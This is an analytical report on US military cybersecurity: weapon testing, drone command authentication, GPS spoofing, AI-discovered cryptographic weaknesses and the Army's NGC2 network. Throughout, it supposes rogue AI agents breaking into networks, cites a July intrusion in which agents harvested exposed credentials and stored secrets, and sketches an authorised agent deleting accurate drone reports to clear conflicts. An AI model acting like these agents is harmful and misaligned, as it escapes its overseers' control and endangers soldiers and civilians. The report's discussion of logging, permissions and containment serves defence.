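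Six of the twelve systems passed, compared with 40 of 132 (30 per cent) over the previous nine years, but twelve systems are too few to prove a trend. If the underlying rate were still 30 per cent, six or more would pass by chance in about one year in eight. The judgement covers missiles, jamming and other dangers as well as hacking, so it does not measure cybersecurity alone.

The rules show firmer signs of improvement. Before about 2014, managers often tried to avoid cybersecurity tests by arguing that they had no cybersecurity requirements to meet. That argument would no longer work, because every system now needs cybersecurity testing during development, even prototypes that may later join a military network, according to *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, a briefing from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering.

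DOT&E has fewer people available for enforcement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reorganised the office in a memo of 27 May 2025, cited in a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026). GAO (2026) reviewed the change and concluded that the staff cuts since then limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. DOT&E staff told the auditors they worried the armed services might use the faster track to avoid some of the tests the law otherwise requires.

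Much about the cybersecurity of individual weapons remains unknown to the public, for different reasons. A missing result does not mean that a weapon is safe or that it failed. DOT&E put its findings on how the Navy's MQ-4C Triton, a large surveillance drone, withstands cyberattack in a classified report in May 2025. The Navy has meanwhile kept fielding new versions of the Triton without operational testing. DOT&E had too little data to judge whether the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, the set of systems that US Cyber Command uses for its own operations, would keep working under attack. DOT&E also stopped overseeing operational tests of one ship-launched missile in July 2025 and will not assess its cybersecurity.

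### What a pass is worth

The failures in GAO's study apply fairly directly to AI agents. If two people with simple tools could get into a weapon in an hour, an agent able to find new vulnerabilities could probably do it too, provided it could reach the system. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence that a weapon would resist an agent, because it shows only that a few people did not get in with the time they had and within the areas they were permitted to attack.

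Suppose four testers work eight hours a day for ten days, 320 hours in all, and find no way in. If their chance of success is the same in every hour, the result rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a success rate higher than about three break-ins in 320 hours, or one every 107 hours. (At that rate, a team working 320 hours would still find no way in about 5 per cent of the time.) A hundred copies of an agent as good as the testers would put in 107 hours of work in a little over an hour.

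This example overstates the agent's advantage in one respect, because copies of the same model tend to try the same ideas and would duplicate work. The July agents reduced that duplication by sharing their findings. Extra copies also do not help if the model cannot recognise a flaw or if none of them can reach the system. Still, the calculation shows why a few weeks of human testing reveals little about how a system would fare against an attacker with far more hours available. A mathematical proof about software, such as the one used for a helicopter drone that a red team attacked for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, does not depend on hours of testing in the same way.

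Human testers can walk up to a vehicle or plug something into it, and they often receive design documents. In those respects, their attacks are a harder test than a remote AI agent's would be. But testers stop when something becomes dangerous and stay off networks they aren't permitted to test, while a rogue agent may not keep to either limit. DOT&E still lists networks and subsystems that are off-limits to cyber testing among the limitations of its fiscal 2025 tests.

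The Pentagon has known for years that its red teams fall short of the best human attackers. ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting, reported that DOT&E found this gap in fiscal 2018, after more than 50 assessments. Around the same time, according to the security news site OODA Loop, DOT&E warned that the military was especially ill-equipped for automated attacks and the spread of AI in hacking. In fiscal 2022, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, shortages of people and money still limited its ability to test against teams imitating a hostile state. A year later DOT&E again asked for more red teams, and it repeated the request in its latest annual report. If the Pentagon has too few testers to imitate the attackers it planned for, it can't imitate hundreds of AI agents working day and night.

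AI agents could in principle fill the gap by doing some of the testing, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon's red teams used them against weapon systems in 2025 or 2026. DOT&E's latest report describes other preparations for AI. The office completed a study for the Senate Armed Services Committee on how to test whether AI systems survive attack, and its intelligence unit worked on models of AI-controlled enemy electronic warfare equipment. Those models help test radars and jammers, but they do not test whether an agent could move through a command network.

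An office short of testers has an obvious reason to try AI agents, but it also has reason to be cautious, because the July intrusion began with a hacking test too. A Pentagon team that used agents to attack a weapon would have to be sure that the agents could not reach anything connected to it. GAO found in 2018 that programme offices often did not know everything their weapons were connected to.

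### Would ordinary security be enough?

Most of the problems GAO's auditors described were ordinary carelessness: default passwords, unencrypted messages, old flaws left unfixed, and ignored alarms and logs. One could conclude that the Pentagon needs no special defence against AI, because the security measures any competent bank takes would shut out most agents along with most human intruders.

There is good evidence that basic security measures would help against rogue AI agents. The 49 assessments that DOT&E ran in fiscal 2022 suggested that even a partial move to zero trust helps protect important missions, as long as the defenders are well trained. In the July intrusion, the agents benefited from credentials that people had left exposed. Better passwords and faster repairs would also help against every attacker the Pentagon already worries about, so they would be worth paying for even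 if no rogue AI agent ever attacked a weapon system.

However, the findings are a poor guide to the flaws that would remain after such a clean-up. Testers with only a few days take the easiest way in, so their reports mostly describe simple flaws. A weapon with good passwords may still have many subtler flaws that no team has had time to look for. GAO also noted that attackers can combine several seemingly minor flaws into a serious attack. Finding these combinations takes patience, and people have little chance to do it in a short test.

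The Pentagon also has to patch its weapons before attackers can exploit known flaws. Officials in one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install a patch within 21 days of its release, but that testing it fully could take months, since a faulty update to an aircraft or missile could be catastrophic. Some weapons can receive updates only when they return to particular bases. Attackers can use the public announcement of a patch to find the flaw it fixes. These delays were a tolerable risk when few people had the skill to do this quickly. Capable AI agents shorten the time between the announcement and an attack, and the Pentagon cannot speed up its patching by the same amount without skipping safety checks.

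Limits on what an authorised user can do are the useful measures against an AI model that the armed forces have installed themselves. One weapon system in GAO's study restricted each user to the functions their job required. These restrictions failed because the system's internal messages were unencrypted, so a regular user could read an administrator's password and gain the administrator's powers.

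## Drone radio links and the authentication of commands

An eavesdropper had to get inside that weapon to read its internal messages. A drone's radio link has no such barrier, so anyone in range with a suitable receiver can pick up the drone's signals, and anyone with a transmitter can send their own. The link has to rely on encryption and authentication instead.

Four incidents from 2009 to 2012 are still the usual public examples of what can go wrong. The Pentagon has had time since then to fix the weaknesses they exposed. Outsiders demonstrably steered a drone in only one of the incidents, and those outsiders were researchers whom the government had invited to try.

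### Video without encryption

In July 2009, US forces in Iraq found files of American drone video on a captured militant's laptop. The Pentagon acknowledged the interceptions that December, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. Small Wars Journal's *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (2009) excerpts the newspaper's article, which said that militants had used $26 commercial software to watch live video from Predators, armed drones that the United States flew over Iraq and Afghanistan. The link that carried the video to the ground was not encrypted.

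Iraqi insurgents intercepted video from American drones, but a senior defence official said there was no evidence that they had jammed or controlled the aircraft, according to HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says*. Commands travel on a different channel from the video. The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* objected to the word because headlines about "hacked" drones had led some readers to think insurgents could fly them. The video could still show insurgents which buildings and roads the Americans were interested in.

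The US government had known about the weakness since the 1990s but assumed that local adversaries would not know how to exploit it, according to The Daily Beast (2009). De Luce (2009) wrote in *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones* that senior officers reportedly dismissed the risk again in 2004. The Journal's article, quoted by Willison (2009) in *17th December 2009*, also mentions drawbacks of encryption: delays, a higher price for the Predator, and a worry that American units and their allies would find it harder to share urgent pictures.

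The Pentagon weighed a known cost against a guess about what insurgents could do, and the guess was wrong because a cheap program did the technical work for them. AI makes such guesses even less reliable, since an agent can supply technical knowledge that a local adversary lacks. A rogue AI agent on a computer network would still need a radio receiver near the drone, which it could get only by gaining access to a computer connected to one.

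### How a drone checks a command

Encryption would have stopped the insurgents from watching, but encryption alone does not prove who sent a message. An attacker who cannot read an encrypted command can still record it and retransmit it later, and the drone would decrypt the copy just as it decrypted the original. With some kinds of encryption, an attacker can also change a message without reading it. Authentication addresses both problems by using a shared key, a counter and a short tag.

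Before the flight, the crew load the same secret key into the ground station and the drone. When they send a command, the ground station puts the command, the key and the current value of a counter that rises with each command through a mathematical function, which produces a short string of bits called a tag. The station transmits the command, the counter value and the tag, but never the key. The drone repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and ignores the command if the tags don't match, which happens when someone without the key has invented or altered it. A genuine command that someone has recorded and sent again will have a matching tag, so the drone also ignores any command whose counter value is no higher than the last one it accepted.

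MAVLink, an open protocol for messages between small drones and their ground stations, offers this protection as an option called signing. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* specifies 13 extra bytes for each signed message: 8 bits to identify the link, 48 for a timestamp and 48 for the tag. The timestamp, which serves as the counter, measures time since the start of 2015 in units of ten microseconds and must increase with every message on a link. Signing does not encrypt messages, so anyone who receives one can still read it.

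A 48-bit tag can take 2⁴⁸ values, or about 281 trillion. Suppose an attacker without the key sends a forged command over and over, with a different tag each time, and the drone checks 1,000 of them a second. On average the attacker will have to try half of the possible tags:

2⁴⁷ ÷ 1,000 per second ≈ 1.4 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 4,500 years

An attacker who guesses tags throughout a one-hour flight has about a 1 in 78 million chance of success. A cleverer attacker does no better, because if the key is random and the function is sound, wrong guesses don't help predict the right tag. Running many copies of an AI agent doesn't help either, because the drone can receive and check only so many messages a second. Even at 100,000 messages a second, guessing the right tag would take about 45 years on average.

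Message signing protects a drone only if someone turns it on and loads a key. It is off by default in PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, according to the manual page *MAVLink Message Signing*. If signing is on but no key is loaded, the autopilot accepts every message. One practical reason to leave signing off is that software that does not support it has to discard signed messages, so one old component can cut a crew off from their own drone. Large military drones use other protections, mostly secret, which cannot be inferred from MAVLink's defaults. But armies now also buy small drones by the thousand, and many of these are derived from civil designs.

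If authentication is good, an attacker does better to look for a way around it. One target is the handling of keys, which someone has to generate, load at both ends, and replace after the enemy captures a drone that contains one. The program that checks the authentication tags may also have a flaw, and DARPA tried to rule out such flaws in a helicopter drone by mathematical proof. A rogue AI agent that controls the ground station can send commands with valid tags.

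### Malware at Creech Air Force Base

Crews at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada flew Predators and Reapers, a larger armed drone, over war zones overseas. In September 2011 the Air Force found malware at the base. The Air Force said in a statement, reprinted in Dark Reading's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011), that the malware was on stand-alone systems and on portable hard drives approved for moving information between systems. General Robert Kehler, then head of US Strategic Command, thought it had probably arrived when someone changed a hard drive by hand. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Treating a Virus*, he said it had affected only supporting parts of a ground control station, and no aircraft.

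Creech lacked a reliable check on what the portable drives carried from one computer to another. Encrypting or authenticating the radio link would have made no difference.

Accounts differ on what the malware did and who noticed it. The first press reports described a program that recorded every key the pilots pressed. The Air Force called it a common type of credential stealer and declassified some details to say that control of the aircraft "was never in question", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Force says drone computer virus poses ‘no threat’* (2011). The Air Force also said that its network defenders, the 24th Air Force, detected the malware on 15 September and told the base. But Shachtman (2011), in *Get Hacked, Don’t Tell*, wrote that officials at Creech had known for two weeks without telling the 24th, which found out from the news blog Danger Room. The public record does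 not resolve this contradiction.

The Air Force's own account is only partly reassuring, because if the malware was an ordinary credential stealer, it may have reached a drone base's computers without anyone targeting them, much as the Slammer worm reached a nuclear plant in 2003. Nobody has shown that the malware sent credentials to an outsider, which would have been difficult from stand-alone machines. But a rogue AI agent on the same computers could do more than collect credentials.

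### False positions

In early December 2011, Iran announced that it had an RQ-170, a stealthy, unarmed American surveillance drone. The claim was true, and the aircraft looked largely intact. How Iran got it is still disputed.

Iran's first reports conflicted. Some said its forces had shot the drone down, while the semi-official Fars news agency quoted an officer as saying an electronic warfare unit had taken control of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drone 'downed' by Iran may have been lost over Afghanistan* (2011). In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed engineer then gave a different explanation, that Iran had fed the drone a false position. A senior US official told Fox News this was "ludicrous". General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force chief of staff, later said the Air Force knew the cause of the loss and Iran had nothing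 to do with it, but SecurityWeek reported that the Air Force would not release details.

In *Iranians Capture U.S. Drone*, Schneier (2011) found neither the Iranian nor the American explanation satisfactory. He thought, judging from the pictures, that the drone had neither been shot down nor crashed. A simple malfunction made little sense to him, because the drone's fail-safes should have brought it home. He assumed that strong encryption protected the command channel, so a takeover in flight would have meant a serious design failure.

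The accounts of the loss differ on which protection, if any, was missing. If Iran took over the controls, the drone lacked effective authentication of commands. If the engineer was right, the drone lacked a way to verify its position. If the American account is correct, security had nothing to do with the loss, and the equipment failed, including whatever should have brought the drone back when something went wrong. The public evidence does not prove any of these accounts, although the case is often cited as proof that Iran hijacked a drone.

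Six months later, researchers showed that a false position could defeat at least a civil drone's navigation. Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin did so in June 2012 at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security, according to the university's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012). They took control of the drone's course in flight by "spoofing", or sending imitation satellite navigation signals. Humphreys (2012), in *Taking It to the House*, told a congressional subcommittee that July about the demonstration, which took place at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico.

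The drone's navigation signal was not authenticated. WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012) described civil GPS signals as "unencrypted and unauthenticated". An ordinary receiver therefore could not verify that a signal came from a satellite. Even perfect command authentication would not have helped, because nobody forged a command and the autopilot kept working, but with the wrong position.

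The Texas demonstration makes the Iranian engineer's story only slightly more plausible. Military GPS receivers can use encrypted signals that are far harder to imitate, and the United States has not disclosed what the RQ-170 relied on. Civil receivers now have better defenses too. In July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites began an operational service that lets receivers authenticate the navigation data. A drone can also check its satellite position against its motion sensors or camera images of the ground.

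### AI and the mathematics behind the keys

The 4,500-year figure holds only if the mathematics has no shortcut, and AI systems have become good at looking for shortcuts. In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. An Anthropic researcher had developed the attack with the model Mythos Preview. The company also published an attack on a weakened form of AES, one of the most common ciphers. Neither attack affected systems in use.

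Anthropic's results of 30 November 2026 drew far more attention. They concern public-key cryptography. Unlike MAVLink, which uses a shared key, this gives each party a private key to keep and a public key it can give to anyone. Two computers can use such keys to agree on a shared secret without any earlier contact, and a manufacturer can use them to sign a software update so that a drone can check where the update came from. Large quantum computers, if anyone manages to build them, would break the public-key methods that have been standard for decades, so the US standards agency, NIST, released replacements in 2024. The main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

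An internal research version of Claude found the new results, which fill four papers. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one describes an attack and the other three support the security of lattice systems. The attack would run on a quantum computer and exploits the extra structure that makes the lattices in NIST's standards efficient. The number of steps it needs is "quasi-polynomial", which means that it grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected as the problem gets bigger. In a simplified case, an attack on a problem of size n takes n^(log₂ n) steps, so doubling n multiplies the number of steps by 2n². With an exponential attack that takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling n squares the number of steps, which is a far greater increase when n is large.

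This advantage appears only at sizes far beyond those in use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers who had seen the results two weeks early, estimates that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need much less computation but are still far from feasible. The standards keep n fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so they do not grow in the way that favours the new attack. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system.

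The panel expects others to improve the attack soon, but thinks it is unclear whether any improvement will threaten real systems. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and designing systems so that owners can replace one method quickly. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised those already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a hasty mistake was the greater risk.

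A warning that same week matters more in practice to armed forces. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant methods. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed that the discovery was valid and unrelated to the lattice papers.

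No agency has named the affected methods. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's instructions that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used group of public-key methods, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, drew a similar conclusion in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). These are informed guesses, and the NSA's guidance does not say that anyone has broken these methods.

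If they are right, a drone's command tags might stay secure while its software updates became unsafe. The NSA's list of methods to look for, as Valsorda quotes it, contains only public-key methods, which MAVLink's tag does not use. But many systems use public-key methods to distribute the shared keys and to sign software.

The NSA is especially worried about enemies who record encrypted messages now to decrypt them years later. Most drone video loses its value long before then, and a forged command is useless once the flight is over. Long-lived hardware is a bigger problem. If a drone's circuits can check only one kind of signature, its owner may have to replace them when that kind is no longer secure. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA had warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Major US weapons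 take so long to build that some programmes chose their cryptography long before AI could do this kind of mathematics.

These discoveries also weaken the assumption that skilled attackers are few. Breaking a cipher used to require some of the world's best mathematicians, most of whom worked for governments or published their findings. An unreleased AI model can now do some of that work, and an unreleased model was behind most of the July intrusion. A rogue AI agent based on such a model could conceivably find a weakness before any defender knew of it. But the agents in July got in through software flaws and exposed credentials, which will probably remain easier to find than a flaw in a good cipher.

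### Jamming, fibre and autonomy

Authentication does not prevent jamming, in which an enemy drowns out the crew's signal with radio noise. A jammed drone can still reject forged commands, but it doesn't receive the real ones. Heavy jamming by both sides in Ukraine has changed how engineers build drones.

By 2025, the Russian and Ukrainian armies were flying large numbers of small attack drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries commands and video, often over 10 to 20 kilometres. Radio jamming does not affect this link, and an eavesdropper would need physical access to the fibre. The spool adds weight, and the fibre can snag or break.

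Other drones need less of a link, or none. Often, a pilot selects a target on the screen and the drone's computer follows it for the last stretch, where jamming tends to be worst. In July 2025 Auterion, a company led by the creator of PX4, said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 such guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. Some drones can fly much further alone. After Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025, its security service said some of the drones had lost their signal and used AI to complete the mission along a route planned in advance. Drones that navigate by comparing camera images with stored maps also don't need satellite signals, which removes the weakness that the Texas team demonstrated.

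Each of these changes closes a way in for an outside intruder. A rogue AI agent, however capable, cannot forge a radio command to a drone that has no radio receiver. It would have to act through the computer at the crew's end of the fibre, or reach the drone's software, maps or target data before take-off. Creech and the Soviet typewriters show that people sometimes carry harmful code or hardware past a barrier themselves.

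The crew can control a fibre-guided drone until the fibre breaks, but many of these drones have no backup radio. If an autonomous drone loses its link, the crew may be unable to call off an attack, even if the vehicle they selected turns out to be an ambulance. Lost-link rules and separate shutdown channels can preserve some control, but an enemy can jam a shutdown channel or try to imitate it.

Jamming has also been one of the cheapest ways to stop somebody else's drone. If a rogue AI agent, or a fault in the onboard AI, sent a radio-controlled drone towards the wrong people, they could try to jam it. Jamming would not stop a drone that needs no signal, and the drone's own side may also be unable to stop it without shooting it down.

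## The US Army's battlefield command network and its 2025 security memo

Even a drone that needs no radio link flies to a target that someone chose on a computer, and the US Army is connecting the computers its soldiers use to choose targets. Its new network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), replaces older systems that each did one job, such as directing artillery or managing airspace. According to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), everyone from a single soldier to a corps (a force of several divisions) will work from the same data.

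GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes the four layers in which the Army manages NGC2. The transport layer consists of radios and satellite links, and the infrastructure layer consists of servers and cloud storage. The data layer supplies every application with information from a common source, and the Army expects it to offer AI services as well. Soldiers use the application layer, which includes a shared map of the battlefield.

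Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a $100 million agreement in 2025 to build a prototype with the 4th Infantry Division. Its partners included Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir, according to Inside Defense's *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype*. A team led by Lockheed Martin built another version with the 25th Infantry Division.

*Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that soldiers at a large test in the Mojave Desert in July 2026 were using new drones that were not yet connected to NGC2. An intruder in the network could not have used it to steer those drones, but could have changed what commanders saw on the map and therefore where they sent the drones.

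### What one break-in can reach

An attacker who breaks into a separate supply system learns about fuel and ammunition, but has to break into another system to reach the artillery plans. With a shared data layer, one break-in is enough to reach both, unless the designers build limits into the layer.

Suppose that forty applications draw on the same data, and that an intruder has a 1 per cent chance of getting into any given one in a year. If each application can reach only its own data, the artillery plans are exposed to that 1 per cent risk. If every application can reach everything, the intruder needs only one of the forty, and the chance of reaching the plans is:

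1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33 per cent

The 1 per cent figure is invented, and the calculation treats the applications' flaws as independent. Real applications share components and therefore flaws, which would lower the result somewhat. It would still be well above 1 per cent unless nearly all the flaws were shared.

A shared layer can also help defenders. Dozens of old systems each have their own passwords and logs, if they keep logs at all, whereas a common layer gives the Army one place to check and record requests. NGC2 could therefore be safer than the systems it replaces, but only if those checks exist and work, which they did not in September 2025, according to the Army's own reviewer.

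### The memo of 5 September 2025

The reviewer was Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, who was responsible for authorising the prototype. The trade publication Breaking Defense obtained Chiulli's memo first. Reuters also saw it and reported its main findings in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo* (Stone, 2025).

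Chiulli wrote, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," and added that the Army could not verify the security of the software either. Any authorised user could open all the applications and data, regardless of clearance or job, and the platform did not log what they did. It also ran third-party software that the Army had not assessed. One application had 25 high-severity flaws, and three more each had over 200 flaws still to be assessed. Chiulli thought an adversary was so likely to gain "persistent undetectable access" that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk".

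Counts of software flaws tend to overstate the danger, because many flaws are harmless or out of an attacker's reach. The missing log is harder to discount, because without one nobody could show afterwards whether anyone had misused the prototype.

In the memo, as quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Chiulli also criticised the Army for "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight, and warned of insiders as well as outside attackers.

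Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns during normal development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Palantir's claim is consistent with the memo, since the flaws Chiulli counted were in other companies' applications.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, did not dispute the findings. He told Reuters that the Army had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo* quotes a statement from that week in which he described the memo as part of a process for "triaging cybersecurity vulnerabilities". Army officials said the repairs allowed an exercise on 15 September to go ahead on time,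 according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2 control*.

The Army's own staff found the faults in a prototype, before most units had it, which counts in the Army's favour. Ten days is enough time to repair an application or switch on logging, but very little time to decide what each user in a division needs to see, so the access problem probably took longer to fix than the exercise date suggests. The prototype was also in serious use by then. An Anduril article of 30 September, which Stone quotes, described soldiers using it to fire 26 live howitzer missions.

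### From prototype to corps

On 22 June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead a common data layer for all its units. Palantir remains a partner, and Raft supplies tools for finding and translating data, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Lockheed Martin still runs the 25th Infantry Division's installation but will use the common layer. Data, applications, AI models and other military systems will pass through Anduril's Lattice software, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026). A serious flaw in Lattice could now affect every unit that uses it, whereas with two rival designs, a flaw in one might not have affected the other.

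The Army is expanding the network quickly. A contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years will first take the data layer to I Corps, which commands four divisions across the Pacific. In October the Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million to build more applications, according to *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026). The III Armored Corps in Texas is getting the radios and servers first and the software later, according to *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026). The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but Army Secretary Dan Driscoll wants to finish the divisions in two or three years. In May, eight months after Chiulli had warned about the risk of going too fast, Driscoll told senators that the biggest risk to the Army's modernisation was "not going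 fast enough", according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline*.

By August 2026, NGC2 included more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Army officials told Axios they had excluded vendors who could not meet the security requirements. They said staff scan each application's code and assess its risks before it joins the network, and keep scanning it afterwards. In a recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an attacker had got into it.

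If these accounts are accurate, the Army has dealt with much of what Chiulli found. The memo's contents are well established because journalists at two outlets saw it. But the accounts of the repairs come from the people responsible for the system, and there is little outside evidence that the repairs work. GAO's auditors examined NGC2 until August 2026 but concentrated on its schedule and cost. They cited an evaluation by the Army's own test command of an exercise in January and February 2026, several months after Garciga said most of the faults were fixed. That evaluation left a review of the system's vulnerabilities to future tests.

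The Army also said that its May 2026 exercise included cyberattacks based on real threats, but its announcement gave no results. A DefenseScoop reporter spent four days at the Mojave test and described overheating equipment and dropped connections in *‘Ready, but not done’*. Those observations concern the network's reliability, which doesn't show how easy it is to break into.

The Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) does not list NGC2 among its Army programmes for fiscal 2025, but the prototype was only months old when that year ended. The Army did test an older command-post system against a simulated attacker in fiscal 2024. DOT&E's *Command Post Computing Environment/Tactical Server Infrastructure (CPCE/TSI)* concluded that this system could survive cyberattack when trained cyber soldiers defended it. A similar public assessment of NGC2 would be better evidence than the officials' assurances.

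### Checking every request

The memo describes access and logging practices that are nearly the opposite of zero trust, in which the network checks each request because an intruder may already be inside.

On a zero-trust network, the staff officer's request for pictures of the bridge goes to a checkpoint in front of the data, which engineers call a policy enforcement point. Software there checks the officer's identity, whether the tablet is registered and up to date, and whether the officer's job requires those pictures. If all the checks pass, the checkpoint releases only the pictures and records the release. If the officer asks for the artillery plans a minute later, the software runs the checks again. Engineers also divide the network into small zones, so that an intruder who gets into one meets another checkpoint at the next. In the example of the forty applications, such limits would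 bring the 33 per cent risk back down towards 1 per cent.

A system can check every request without making the user type a password each time. An early version of the NGC2 tablet software made soldiers repeatedly enter long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors change it so that soldiers log in once and other checks run in the background. This is sensible, because soldiers under fire will bypass security that puts their lives at risk, but it makes the background checks more important if someone else picks up the tablet.

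Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who heads the agency that runs the Pentagon's shared networks, described another limit in November 2026. A corps commander may accept risks with data inside the corps, but anything leaving for SIPRNet, the military's secret-level network, has to pass through a security device. Stanton said he would not let a commander's "dirty data" into SIPRNet (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*). The device should keep a break-in at one corps from spreading to the rest of the military, but it does less to protect the corps itself, where an intruder may already be close to the weapons systems.

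The Pentagon has set itself a deadline of 30 September 2027, the end of fiscal 2027, to reach what it calls "target level" zero trust. For ordinary computer systems, this means achieving 91 specific outcomes, with 61 more advanced ones due by fiscal 2032, according to SC Media's *Updated Pentagon zero trust strategy release imminent*. A Pentagon adviser expected to release a second strategy, extending the approach to weapons, around March 2026.

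The part of the system that identifies users is behind. In November 2026, Stanton's agency was still looking for a company to build a prototype of a new identity system, which it calls the "critical first layer" of zero trust. Mitchell (2026), in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*, reported that the existing system has scattered user directories, severe delays and old rules that cannot account for changing circumstances. Companies had until 30 November to submit proposals, ten months before the Pentagon's zero-trust deadline. The Pentagon may reach its target on paper by then, but checks that depend on knowing who is making a request will be only as reliable as the identity system.

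People also have to run the checks properly. Stanton said it was "a dream" to expect a military command to operate such a complex network without training, and the test office's good verdict on the older command-post system also depended on trained defenders. In *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust*, Bernstein (2026) wrote on 3 December about a reported data breach at Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud-computing platform. Experts in the article described zero trust as a moving target that no organisation reaches once and for all.

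### When the user is a program

Stanton called the July intrusion at Hugging Face "eye-opening", but he saw no need for separate defences against AI models that go rogue. "It doesn't matter if it was intentional or not," he told Harper, because the same measures keep an AI-driven attacker out.

For the software flaws in Chiulli's memo, the same defences work against foreign spies and rogue AI agents. Either can get in through a flaw in an unassessed application, and repairing the flaw stops both. An agent's persistence is a reason to repair flaws faster.

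His argument is weaker for an agent that the Army has let in. Unrestricted access is dangerous with human users too, but people have limits that software lacks. A supply officer who could open every intelligence file would not have time to read them all, and would know that snooping can lead to a court martial. An agent is not deterred by punishment, and it can read every file in an afternoon if it expects to find something useful for its task, as the July agents did with OpenAI's stored secrets.

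The missing log matters more for the same reason. Users are more careful when they know the network records their actions, but a log doesn't deter an agent in this way, so it helps only if a person or a program reads it in time to act. The log also has to show which actions were the agent's. If an agent works inside an officer's session, the log records its actions as the officer's, and the agent can use all of the officer's permissions.

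Agents should therefore have their own accounts. Administrators can then give an agent less access than the officer it works for, see its actions separately from the officer's, and cut it off without locking the officer out. On the network Chiulli reviewed, separate accounts would have achieved little, because every account could open everything and nobody could see what any account did.

A zero-trust network checks whether a user may do something, so even a well-built one can let an agent do harm with permissions it properly holds. Suppose the Army assigns an agent to resolve conflicting reports of enemy vehicles and lets it edit them. One drone keeps correctly reporting a tank company that no other source has seen, and the agent deletes its reports because that is the quickest way to remove the conflicts. Every check passes because each deletion comes from the right account and concerns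 data the agent may edit. As a result, the tank company is missing from the commander's map.

The Army could let agents read reports but require a person to approve deletions, or keep the originals so that staff can restore them. It could also cap how many records an agent may change in an hour. All of these measures take time, and the Army is building NGC2 to save time. Narrow permissions have another drawback, because an agent that cannot see the artillery data cannot notice that a planned strike would hit a friendly unit. An agent that can combine more data is more useful, but it can also do more damage if it pursues the wrong goal.

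The agents that defend the network may have the widest permissions. Stanton said the Pentagon must conduct cyber defence "agentically" and automate changes to its networks, or it will not keep pace with enemies who use AI. A defensive agent needs permission to close accounts and disconnect machines, so a mistake could cut off an artillery unit during a battle. Stanton asked his audience to imagine what an automated change would do to the networks they run now. He wants the military to standardise those networks before automating changes to them, so that its staff can see what each change will affect.

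## Air-gapped networks and the AI models now placed inside them

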